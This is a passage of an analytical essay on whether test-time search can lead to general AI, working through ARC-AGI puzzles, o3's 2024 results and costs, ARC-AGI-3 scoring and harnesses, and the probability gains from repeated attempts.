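# Test-time search and problems whose solutions cannot be checked in advance

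## The argument that search is not enough

Test-time search is a way to get better answers from a trained AI system. The system uses extra computation on one problem to produce many possible answers, and keeps one that passes some test. Engineers call the computation a model uses while answering *test-time compute*, as distinct from the computation used in training. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell illustrates the difference with older systems in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). A network that reads handwriting needs a lot of computation to train and very little to recognise a new letter. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, had no training and used an enormous amount of computation at each move. The "reasoning" models that OpenAI introduced in 2024 use a lot of computation for both training and answering.

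Researchers disagree about how far test-time search can go. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025), of the Davos research institute Lab42, argued that trying large numbers of answers cannot be a basis for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could handle the open-ended variety of tasks that people handle. They reasoned that a system can tolerate thousands of wrong answers only if it can find out that they are wrong before acting on them, and that most problems outside mathematics and puzzles do not allow this. They developed the argument from one set of puzzles, and it is easiest to follow with an example from that set.

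### One puzzle, worked by hand

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019 to test whether machines can handle problems they have not met before. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, calls it ARC-AGI-1 and gives its history on a page titled *ARC-AGI-1*. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, and one hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input grid. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, stored as the digits 0 to 9. The rules draw only on what Chollet calls core knowledge: the existence of objects, simple counting and basic geometry. The solver has two guesses, and a guess with a single wrong cell counts as a failure.

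This small puzzle appears in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), a paper on a system that solves such puzzles by writing programs:

```
   Example 1              Example 2              Test
3 3 8     0 0 5        5 5 2     0 0 0        6 3 5     ? ? ?
3 7 0  →  0 7 3        1 0 0  →  0 0 1        6 8 0  →  ? ? ?
5 0 0     8 3 3        0 0 0     2 5 5        4 0 0     ? ? ?
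```

Suppose the solver can build solutions from just two basic steps, or *operations*: mirror the grid left to right, and mirror it top to bottom. Each way of using them is a *candidate*, a proposed solution not yet known to be right or wrong. Mirroring the first input left to right gives 8 3 3 / 0 7 3 / 0 0 5. This candidate fails because the top and bottom rows are swapped. Mirroring top to bottom gives 5 0 0 / 3 7 0 / 3 3 8, which fails too. Doing one after the other gives 0 0 5 / 0 7 3 / 8 3 3, which matches the first output, and the same two steps also reproduce the second output. The solver can then apply them to the test grid and submit 0 0 4 / 0 8 6 / 5 3 6.

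Two wrong candidates came up along the way, but they did no harm because the examples ruled them out before the solver had used a guess. The examples served as a *check*, a procedure that shows whether a solution is right before it is used (often called a "verifier" in the technical literature). *Trialling*, or generate-and-test, means producing candidates and testing them until one passes. *Search* is broader and covers any procedure that explores a set of candidates, whether blindly or guided by something the system has learned.

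Guidance matters because the number of candidates grows very fast with the number of steps. A hundred operations would give ten thousand two-step candidates and ten billion five-step ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* describes this combinatorial explosion as the main obstacle to solving the puzzles by plain enumeration. It reports that Chollet's preferred remedy is to let a neural network suggest where to look. The program-writing system just mentioned takes a similar approach. For each puzzle, a language model writes up to 3,000 short programs and then up to 3,000 repaired versions, and the system runs them all on the examples. One of the models it used, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 1.75% of the test puzzles with a single attempt per puzzle. With 6,000 attempts the same model solved 25.25%, and after further training on its own earlier attempts it reached 44.37%.

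A rule can reproduce the output of every example pair and still be wrong, so Pfister and Jud slightly overstate the case when they write that a rule is correct exactly when it does this. In a small ARC Prize puzzle, each input is a black two-by-two grid with one coloured cell, and the output is the whole grid filled with that colour. The coloured cell is in the left column in all three examples, so the rule "fill the grid with the colour you find in the left column" passes the check. It then fails on the test grid, where the cell is on the right. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* reports cruder cases, in which programs measured the height and width of a grid and returned a stored copy of the example output of that size. Pfister and Jud add that the solver must look for the simplest rule. This excludes the stored copies and perhaps the left-column rule, although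 what counts as simple depends on which operations one starts from. The check in these puzzles is therefore easy to run and very good, but not infallible.

### OpenAI's result of December 2024

For five years computers did poorly at this. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved 21% of the hidden puzzles. Pfister and Jud give 30% as the best result of the next two competitions and 53.5% for the winner in 2024. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported the results of an early version, later known as o3-preview, on 100 unpublished puzzles. ARC Prize tested it at two settings, which differed in the number of *samples*, or complete runs of the model, used for each puzzle.

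| | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens (word fragments) for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost as given by Pfister and Jud | $2,012 | about $346,000 |
| Cost as ARC Prize later priced it | $2,680 | $456,000 |

Both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per run, so the larger token budget increased the number of runs, not their length. Using about 170 times as many tokens cut the share of unsolved puzzles roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

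The dollar figures estimate what a customer might have paid, not what OpenAI spent. At first OpenAI had announced no price for the larger setting, and ARC Prize said only that it used about 172 times as much compute as the smaller one. Multiplying the smaller setting's $2,012 by 172 gives the $346,000 that Pfister and Jud report. Willison did the same calculation in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* for a separate run on 400 public puzzles and got about $1.15 million. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, which according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* could have meant ten times the first estimate. The current figure of $456,000, or $4,560 per puzzle, dates from December 2025 and is based on a list price of $80 per million tokens. Both revisions repriced the same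 amount of computation. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one behind the December result. It used less test-time compute and solved 41% or 53% of the same set, depending on the setting. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes two later versions of the benchmark, the latest of which is interactive. Pfister and Jud, however, set out to explain the December result, and they took their explanation largely from Chollet.

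Chollet thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of small programs learned from human writing. Given a prompt, it fetches the program that fits best and runs it. It cannot combine several of them into a new program for a new task, but on his account o3 can. OpenAI had not said how o3 worked, so Chollet wrote that "we can only speculate". He supposed that o3 searches through possible *chains of thought* (written sequences of reasoning steps) and that a second model probably judges which are worth pursuing, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero explores a tree of moves. Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the comparison with tree search misguided and believed that o3 could be a single language model writing out its reasoning in one pass. As Mitchell understood it, the 1,024 runs were independent and the most frequent answer was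 selected.

Chollet also pointed out a weakness in how chains of thought are checked. In the worked puzzle, a computer can run each candidate on the example grids and compare the results. A chain of thought is prose, so a computer cannot run it this way, and only another model can assess it. Chollet warned that this assessment may go wrong on unfamiliar material. If he was right, the o3 result is not a clear example of search with a reliable check.

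### Skill and intelligence

Chollet agrees with Pfister and Jud that o3 is not AGI, but they disagree about what its score means. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and said that brute computing power alone did not explain it. Pfister and Jud attribute the score to knowledge and computing resources that together made it possible to search a given space effectively, and they deny that intelligence played any part.

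Pfister and Jud's verdict depends on how they define intelligence. They define a *skill* as the ability to reach a specific goal under specific, known conditions, and *intelligence* as the ability to create new skills, and so to reach goals under previously unknown conditions. The distinction comes from Chollet, who had complained that AI researchers kept mistaking the products of intelligence for intelligence itself. Pfister and Jud consider one agent more intelligent than another to the extent that it reaches more diverse goals, in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. A "world" is anything with changing conditions, from the physical universe to the game of Go, and "knowledge" is everything the agent starts with, including its skills. In short, they mean *general problem-solving*, the ability to reach varied goals under unfamiliar conditions with little prior knowledge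 and few attempts.

Skill and intelligence can replace each other when all the conditions are known. A programmer who can foresee every situation can supply a skill for each, so the machine does not have to work anything out. Pfister and Jud think this is what happened with ARC-AGI. Some entrants in the 2024 competition trained their systems on many artificially generated puzzles, and entrants could run a system on the hidden test set several hundred times and adjust it between runs. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles.

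One could object that no method is good at problems in general, so such a definition has nothing to measure. Pfister and Jud consider this objection in the form of the No Free Lunch theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in these theorems, in the 1990s, that all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible optimisation problem. Suppose, for example, that three closed boxes each hold a prize or nothing, and that all eight arrangements count equally. Whichever box a searcher opens first holds a prize in four of the eight. Whatever the searcher finds there, each remaining box holds a prize in half of the arrangements still possible. No order of opening beats any other, because the contents of the opened boxes give no clue about the rest. Pfister and Jud reply that intelligence is only useful in worlds with some regularity, and that a method can do better than average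 in those worlds if the regularity is built into it. Each built-in assumption speeds the method up where it holds but misdirects it elsewhere. A ready-made list of grid operations looks like such an assumption, which helps to explain why Pfister and Jud give so little credit for solving puzzles with such a list.

The definition makes their verdict on o3 less secure than they suggest. If intelligence is a matter of degree, then high costs and 300 practice puzzles lower o3's intelligence but don't reduce it to zero. Pfister and Jud acknowledge that they have not specified how to measure efficiency or diversity, or how to weigh one against the other, so nobody can say how low o3's intelligence is under their definition.

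### The five premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. o3 achieved its score by massive trialling of combinations of predefined operations.
2. Massive trialling needs a check that the system can run before it commits itself to an answer.
3. Most problems in the physical world and in human affairs allow only one attempt, or a few.
4. A simulation can replace those attempts only where the solver already knows the relevant conditions.
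5. Most such problems come with no ready representation and no given set of operations.

Pfister and Jud conclude that massive trialling of predefined operations "cannot be a basis for AGI".

Their evidence for the claim about o3 is thin. They cite the cost per puzzle and Chollet's sentence that the search "has to explore an enormous number of paths through program space", but omit his caveat that the account it comes from was speculation. They also observe that a small, finite set of operations can express all the core knowledge in the puzzles, and cite a set published by the programmer Michael Hodel. This shows that the puzzles could be solved by combining predefined operations, but not that o3 solved them that way. Mitchell also called the result "brute-force compute" at first, but later withdrew the phrase. She reasoned that "heuristic search" was a better description because a trained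 model generates each chain of thought. The other four premises are about problems, not o3, so if the first is false, the rest still form an argument against trialling, but it may no longer apply to the systems that prompted it.

The worked puzzle shows that search needs a check. ARC-AGI puzzles are favourable to search because their examples let the solver reject any number of candidates before submitting a guess. The solver gets only two guesses, which is no more than many practical problems allow. A shortage of attempts therefore does harm only when the solver also lacks earlier evidence about which candidates are bad.

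Pfister and Jud use everyday examples. Someone who presses the wrong combination of buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and someone who drives a car wrongly may cause a serious accident. Both are *real trials*, in which a candidate is carried out in the world along with its consequences. A spoiled coffee does little harm and the machine can make another, but after a crash there may be no second attempt. Pfister and Jud do not count how many problems resemble either case, so readers have to judge the word "most" in the third premise from their own sense of practical life. They will probably agree with it, at least for problems that involve other people or moving objects.

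They consider simulation as a way around this problem. A robot about to pick up a cup of coffee could first rehearse the grip in a virtual environment and choose one that holds. They answer that this works only if the simulation includes everything relevant, which requires someone to know the conditions already, and under known conditions a skill would be enough. They add that simulation can also fail because the task is too complex, it takes too much computing, or the action has to happen faster than the simulation can run. Their main argument may be too simple, because it treats conditions as either known or unknown. A robot that has never handled a particular cup may still have a good deal of information about weight and friction, and they do not establish how useful a partly accurate simulation would be to it.

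The last premise concerns the stage before any candidate solution exists. The solver must first form a *representation* of the problem by deciding which objects, relations, operations and goal to consider. Pfister and Jud give the example of travelling to a distant place. A traveller can frame this as minimising money and time, and then compare routes on both. Pfister and Jud call the framing "exploration" and the comparing "exploitation", and they regard the framing as by far the harder part. (These words usually mean something else in machine learning, where exploration is trying something new and exploitation is sticking with what has worked.) ARC-AGI puzzles are already framed, since the goal is always to find the simplest rule that turns one grid into another. The coffee machine is a poor example of this difficulty because it has only a few labelled buttons. A better example is a manager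 whose best employees keep leaving, and who starts without a list of permitted moves or even a settled idea of whether the trouble lies in the pay, the work or their own management.

### Two readings of the conclusion

Pfister and Jud's phrase "cannot be a basis for AGI" can be read in two ways, and their paper has support for both. The stronger reading is that search is useless when solutions cannot be tested in advance. This fits their statements that trialling "does not work" for many types of problem and that o3's method suits only a very specific type. The milder reading is that search may help, but something else has to supply the representation, the operations and a reason to prefer one candidate to another. This fits their acknowledgement that a robot can usefully rehearse its grip, and their call for new approaches that reason reliably enough to succeed at the first attempt or soon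 after, along with a new benchmark of unfamiliar simulated worlds in which to test them.

The premises support the milder claim that a method that assumes a check and a set of operations cannot, unaided, solve a problem that comes with neither. They do not show that exploring several candidates is useless for such a problem. A solver might have a fallible estimate of which candidate is best, or a rough idea of what each would lead to, and the argument gives no reason to think that comparing candidates this way is no better than acting on the first one. To refute the claim that search is useless, it would be enough to find one well-documented kind of problem that has no advance check but on which a system does better by producing many candidates than by producing one.

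No such case would refute the claim that search is insufficient. To do that, someone would have to build a system that uses search alone to find its own representation and its own grounds for choosing. It is unclear whether anyone expects this. Chollet, who did more than most to present o3 as a system that searches, has long argued for combining search with learned intuition, and he listed knowledge to draw upon as the first thing a system needs to adapt to anything new. The mild reading therefore establishes little against opponents like him. They disagree with Pfister and Jud about how much search can contribute once the check is unreliable or missing.

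## Whether reasoning models work by massive trialling

Pfister and Jud's first premise is that o3 got its score by trying enormous numbers of combinations of ready-made operations. The program that won the 2020 ARC-AGI competition did work this way, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations by brute force. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this remained the dominant approach for the next three years. It is harder to say whether the premise fits reasoning models, because a language model can spend extra computation on a problem in several ways, some of which look very little like that program.

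### Ways of spending more computation

Brute-force enumeration rules out each combination that fails, but doesn't use the failure to choose which one to try next.

Parallel sampling also does not use the mistakes in one attempt to guide the others. At its larger setting, o3-preview (the version of o3 behind the December 2024 result) ran 1,024 times on each puzzle, and Mitchell understood these runs to be independent. But a trained model writes each candidate, so the candidates cluster around rules that a person might have had in mind, and nobody has to supply a list of operations.

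A model can also try ideas and drop them within a single run. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) quotes some examples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its solution breaks one of the puzzle's requirements, then looks for another arrangement. QwQ 32B proposes that each input row appears three times in the output, then begins to question this after looking at the third output row. Because a failed idea affects what the model tries next, the model may need to try far fewer ideas.

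The length of these deliberations varies enormously. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, or perhaps seventy words, which leaves no room for massive trialling, at least in writing. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 tokens on the same puzzle. Chollet and colleagues add that the higher settings use more tokens even when a puzzle does not strictly need them. The high cost of running o3, on which Pfister and Jud partly relied, is therefore weak evidence that the problems required a large search.

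The method closest to what they describe is the *refinement loop*. A system generates candidates, runs or analyses them to find errors, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats this until a candidate reproduces all the example grids. A loop released by the developer Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original puzzles, from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Refinement loops depend on a check, as Pfister and Jud say search must, but not on a fixed set of operations. One competition entry, by E. Pang, writes its candidates as Python programs and builds up a library of reusable pieces.

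Some solvers hardly search at all. CompressARC, which won third prize among the papers in the 2025 competition, is a tiny neural network with no previous training. For each puzzle, it starts from random settings and gradually adjusts them towards the shortest description of the examples, which takes about twenty minutes on a single graphics card. It never branches into alternative candidates. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, about the same share as the 2020 brute-force program solved on the hidden set. Very different methods can reach similar scores, so we can't tell from a score alone which method a model is using.

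### Why the puzzles became cheap

The price of a good result on ARC-AGI-1 fell from about $4,500 per puzzle with o3-preview to less than $12 in early 2026. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% of the puzzles at $11.64 each, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0% at $1.88, and Gemini 3 Deep Think solved more than 96% at $7.17. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

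The survey reports that the cost fell 390-fold in one year from o3-preview to GPT-5.2 Pro, and attributes this largely to running fewer attempts in parallel. The arithmetic supports this. At ARC Prize's later pricing, each of o3-preview's 1,024 runs cost about $4.45. GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 would have paid for two or three of those runs, and Opus 4.6's $1.88 for less than half of one.

However, o3-preview did worse with fewer runs. With six runs, at about $27 per puzzle, it solved only 75.7%. The newer models solve more puzzles for less money, so individual runs must also have improved. (Token prices differ between models, so dollars are only a rough guide to computation.) Massive parallel sampling therefore looks like a feature of one expensive test in 2024. Even if Pfister and Jud described that test correctly, their description doesn't apply to the models that have since beaten its score.

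The models may have improved because they reason better or because they have had a great deal of practice on similar puzzles.

ARC-AGI puzzles are well suited to practice because a program can check every answer. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, train it on the reasoning behind the correct solutions, and repeat the process with the improved model. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this procedure and estimates that it can scale to millions of puzzles. These could cover the possible rules so densely that the model has little left to work out when given a hidden puzzle. The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

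Its main evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model a prompt containing only grids of digits, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." These are the colours ARC-AGI assigns to 3 and 6, and nothing about the digits suggests them, so the model must have been trained on a good deal of ARC-AGI material. This is unsurprising, since many of the puzzles have been public since 2019, and it does not show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles or their answers. Chollet and colleagues think the exposure helps models on the benchmark but acknowledge that they cannot measure how much.

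Results on ARC-AGI-2 don't settle the matter either. Its designers built it to resist brute force by using rules that take several dependent steps. The survey argues that every kind of system does two to three times worse on it than on ARC-AGI-1, and takes this as a sign of a fundamental weakness in combining rules. That is true of the small systems in the 2025 competition, whose winner reached 24% using large amounts of artificial training data, but not of the largest models. In the survey's own figures, Gemini 3 Deep Think drops only from about 96% on ARC-AGI-1 to 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.5% and 90.4%. But the two benchmarks use the same format, so practice could explain these scores too.

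Whether practice or better reasoning explains most of the gain matters more for Pfister and Jud's verdict on intelligence than for their account of how the models work, because a 2026 model needs few attempts when it answers under either explanation. If practice explains most of the gain, trialling did take place on a huge scale, but during training, where a program could check every result. The model then acquired what Pfister and Jud call a skill, and they would be right that the score is little evidence of intelligence. If better reasoning explains most of the gain, they are wrong about that as well as about how the models work.

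Chollet and colleagues at the ARC Prize take a position close to Pfister and Jud's second premise. They conclude that current models can reliably take over a task when their training covered the subject well and the task provides feedback that a system can verify. They add that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. Testing whether a model can do more requires a kind of problem it has not practised.

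### A benchmark that counts every move

ARC Prize released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It has 135 small games, 110 of them private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button, and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The designers excluded letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make the games unlike existing video games.

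*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes ls20, one of the public games. In the first level, the player has to work out that one object on the grid changes the shape of a key, and that the right shape opens the exit. The second level adds items that top up a limited supply of moves, and the third makes the key's colour matter too. Each level keeps the earlier rules, so a player who has understood the first level has an advantage in the second.

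The score compares the number of actions a system uses with the number a person needs on a first attempt. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation uses the median number of actions among the people who finished it as the human baseline (or the higher of the middle two counts when the number of finishers is even). A system's score for a level is the baseline divided by the system's count, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system needs 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight because a player can sometimes get through the first by luck.

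Suppose that the baseline is 10 actions on each of five levels, and a system finishes three of them:

| Level | Weight | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100% | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25% | 50 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 6.25% | 18.75 |
| 4 | 4 | not finished | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | not reached | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 168.75 divided by 15, or 11.25%. A system can earn a small bonus for beating the human baseline on a level, but the bonus cannot make up for levels it never finished. In official tests, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a model cannot try everything in the game itself, and would score poorly that way even without the limit.

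A player could still avoid this scoring penalty by luck if a few random moves were enough to finish a level. To rule that out, the developers ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they beat no level after the first. They also set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the estimated chance of winning a level by random play. They were more lenient about opening levels, which serve as tutorials. In ls20, a random player wins the first level once in 355 tries.

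The public games may be weaker tests than these precautions suggest. Liew (2026) claims in *Explore Before You Solve* that trivial strategies, such as pressing one key repeatedly, are enough for all 25. The claim comes from a single independent researcher, whose own random player scored zero. It also covers only the public games, while ARC Prize takes its official scores from 55 private ones.

In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize had tried out the format in a preview competition with six games, which showed how well simple exploration can do when extra moves carry little penalty. Rudakov and colleagues entered a program that learned nothing and used no language model. It divided each screen into single-coloured shapes, since a shape was more likely to be a button than an arbitrary cell was, and kept a map of every screen it had seen and the actions that linked them. If the current screen offered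 a promising action it had not tried, it tried it. Otherwise it took the shortest known route to a screen with such an action.

With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, the mapping program solved 19 levels and a random player solved nine. On the three private games, an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write code solved five levels and the random player solved six. In longer runs, which allowed up to 96,000 actions in one game, the mapping program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. It got stuck where there were too many possible screens, and Rudakov and colleagues expect it to fail in any game with chance events or hidden information.

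In 2025, systematic trialling beat language models on these games, but the final scoring removes most of that advantage. A program that takes 5,000 actions to finish a level that takes a person 50 scores 0.01% on that level.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

The leading models did very badly at first. At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%, although it solved 93% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Its successor Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of these two models on the public games, using AI tools for a first pass and people to confirm the findings. It identified three common failures.

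The most frequent failure was to notice what a control did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player must turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 had noted by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. The models also mistook the games for games from their training. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game with the key and the door, as the arcade game Breakout, and wasted its moves testing rules that did not apply. A model could also win a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the theory that clicking teleported its character. It then kept clicking on the targets in the second level, which required pushing shapes into place.

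More attempts would not obviously have helped with any of this. Opus 4.7 had found the right controls for the paint game but didn't understand how they served a goal. ARC Prize also found that Opus tended to settle too early on a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right theory among many others and failed to act on it. GPT-5.5 could evidently generate candidate theories but had trouble choosing among them.

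Part of the trouble lay outside the models. A *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it observations and decides what it can remember. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official test, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames much of this on the official harness. After every move the harness threw away the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When that record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cuts with summaries. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. (ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve every game means that at least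 two of the people who tried each game finished it.)

ARC Prize replied that using the same harness for every model, without any company's special settings, keeps comparisons fair, according to the technology news site The Decoder. That is reasonable for ranking models, but it makes the early scores poor evidence about how models solve problems, because a model that doesn't retain its reasoning between moves will seem unable to build on what it has found.

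Another reason the foundation distrusts specially built harnesses is that they can contain their designers' solutions. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Later claims deserve similar caution. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own general-purpose harness. Opus 5's official score in July 2026 was 30.16%, the highest at that time. Anthropic has not explained why Opus 5 is so much better than its predecessors, and The Decoder considers targeted training data and reinforcement learning (training by reward) plausible causes. If so, the question about practice applies to the games as well as to the older puzzles.

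OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model deliberates.

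| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

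Many news reports compare the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure comes from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% is still very large for a single generation of models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as closed to rival developers, whereas TNW says that it uses documented features available to any OpenAI customer. According to ARC Prize, the adapter provides memory but no advice about the games, which distinguishes it from the harness built at Duke.

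In the table, o3-preview had to cost about 170 times as much to raise its score by twelve percentage points, whereas Astra's better runs were mostly the cheaper ones. Where both harnesses solved a game, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Better runs probably cost less because a model that has worked out the rules finishes quickly, while one that hasn't keeps making moves. Even the runs with reasoning effort set to "none" cost more in total than those at the maximum, so "none" cannot mean that the model did little computing. If the score depended mainly on how many candidates the model could generate, one would expect the expensive runs to do best.

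### Whether the trialling has moved

In the games themselves, Astra did very little trialling. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once the leading models have worked out the rules, they play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that a system able to finish a game would still need far more exploration than a person.

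Astra's notes give some idea of how it managed this. For each game, the model invented a compact notation to record where things were, what each control did and what it planned to do next. One entry reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is a sequence of changes to two of the game's mechanisms, identified by the numbers of their colours. Another pairs operations such as "rotate" with the coordinates of the cells that trigger them. The game provides only keys and clicks, so the model had to identify operations such as "extend", "retract" and "rotate" for itself.

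ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for the rules of combat and another for the patrols' movements. A further program compared their predictions with what happened in the game. Across the games, Astra's tools included search algorithms. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize says that these results reflect the model and its programs together.

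Pfister and Jud could answer that Astra still works by trialling, but in a copy of the game instead of the game itself. For the PRO-LONG test this seems correct, at least in part, since a search program looking for a way past the guards may reject many routes before the player takes a step. But to give this answer, they would have to give up much of their original premise. In 2020 a person had written the operations that the winning program combined, whereas in the PRO-LONG test the model had to work out the rules during play and write them as code before the search could begin. Pfister and Jud had also argued that simulation helps only where someone already knows the conditions. Astra did not know them at the start, but it learned enough of them, in fewer moves than most people need, to build a useful simulation.

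The main scores are harder to interpret because ARC Prize gave Astra no tools for writing programs in those runs. Astra had to compare any plans in its reasoning, which OpenAI keeps hidden. *ARC-AGI-3* does not count reasoning steps, tool calls or internal retries when scoring, so a model could consider ten thousand plans before each move without losing points.

The cost of the best adapter run sets a rough limit on how much the model could have reasoned. The run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. At the list price TNW gives, $50 per million output tokens, that would buy fewer than seven million tokens for a game with several levels. By comparison, o3-preview used about 57 million tokens on a single grid puzzle. The evidence therefore rules out massive trialling in the games, but only makes it less likely in the model's reasoning, because seven million tokens still leave room for a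 great many discarded plans.

If Liew's account of his entry to the public competition is right, a system can score highly for efficiency by doing its trialling before play, when the benchmark doesn't count the computation. He says the program tries out sequences of actions offline, then plays one that worked. It reportedly scored 30%, about the same as Claude Opus 5's official score, though the two may have played different selections of games.

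The games are also much easier to learn from than most of the problems Pfister and Jud had in mind. The player can undo a mistake with one more action, and nothing happens while it is thinking. Every game has a definite goal, and the player knows it has reached the goal when the next level appears. ARC Prize itself says that the benchmark does not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

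The rules also never vary, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. When Astra's program correctly predicted a patrol's movements, the model had good reason to rely on that prediction from then on. A manager who raises salaries and then sees fewer people leave has much less reason to conclude that pay was the problem, because the next group of employees may want something else.

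## How much an imperfect check can be worth

In a game with fixed rules, a player who tries a move learns for certain what it does. Most checks are less reliable. Software tests miss bugs, and a language model that marks a proof may overlook a gap. Even the example grids of an ARC-AGI puzzle can fit a wrong rule, and *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason for allowing a second guess. Pfister and Jud's second premise is that massive trialling needs a check the system can run before committing itself. The premise doesn't specify how good the check has to be, but basic probability answers much of that question.

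### Repeated attempts with a perfect check

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a perfect check, the system succeeds whenever at least one candidate is right. A model that is right 5% of the time reaches 40% with ten attempts, 92% with fifty and more than 99% with a hundred.

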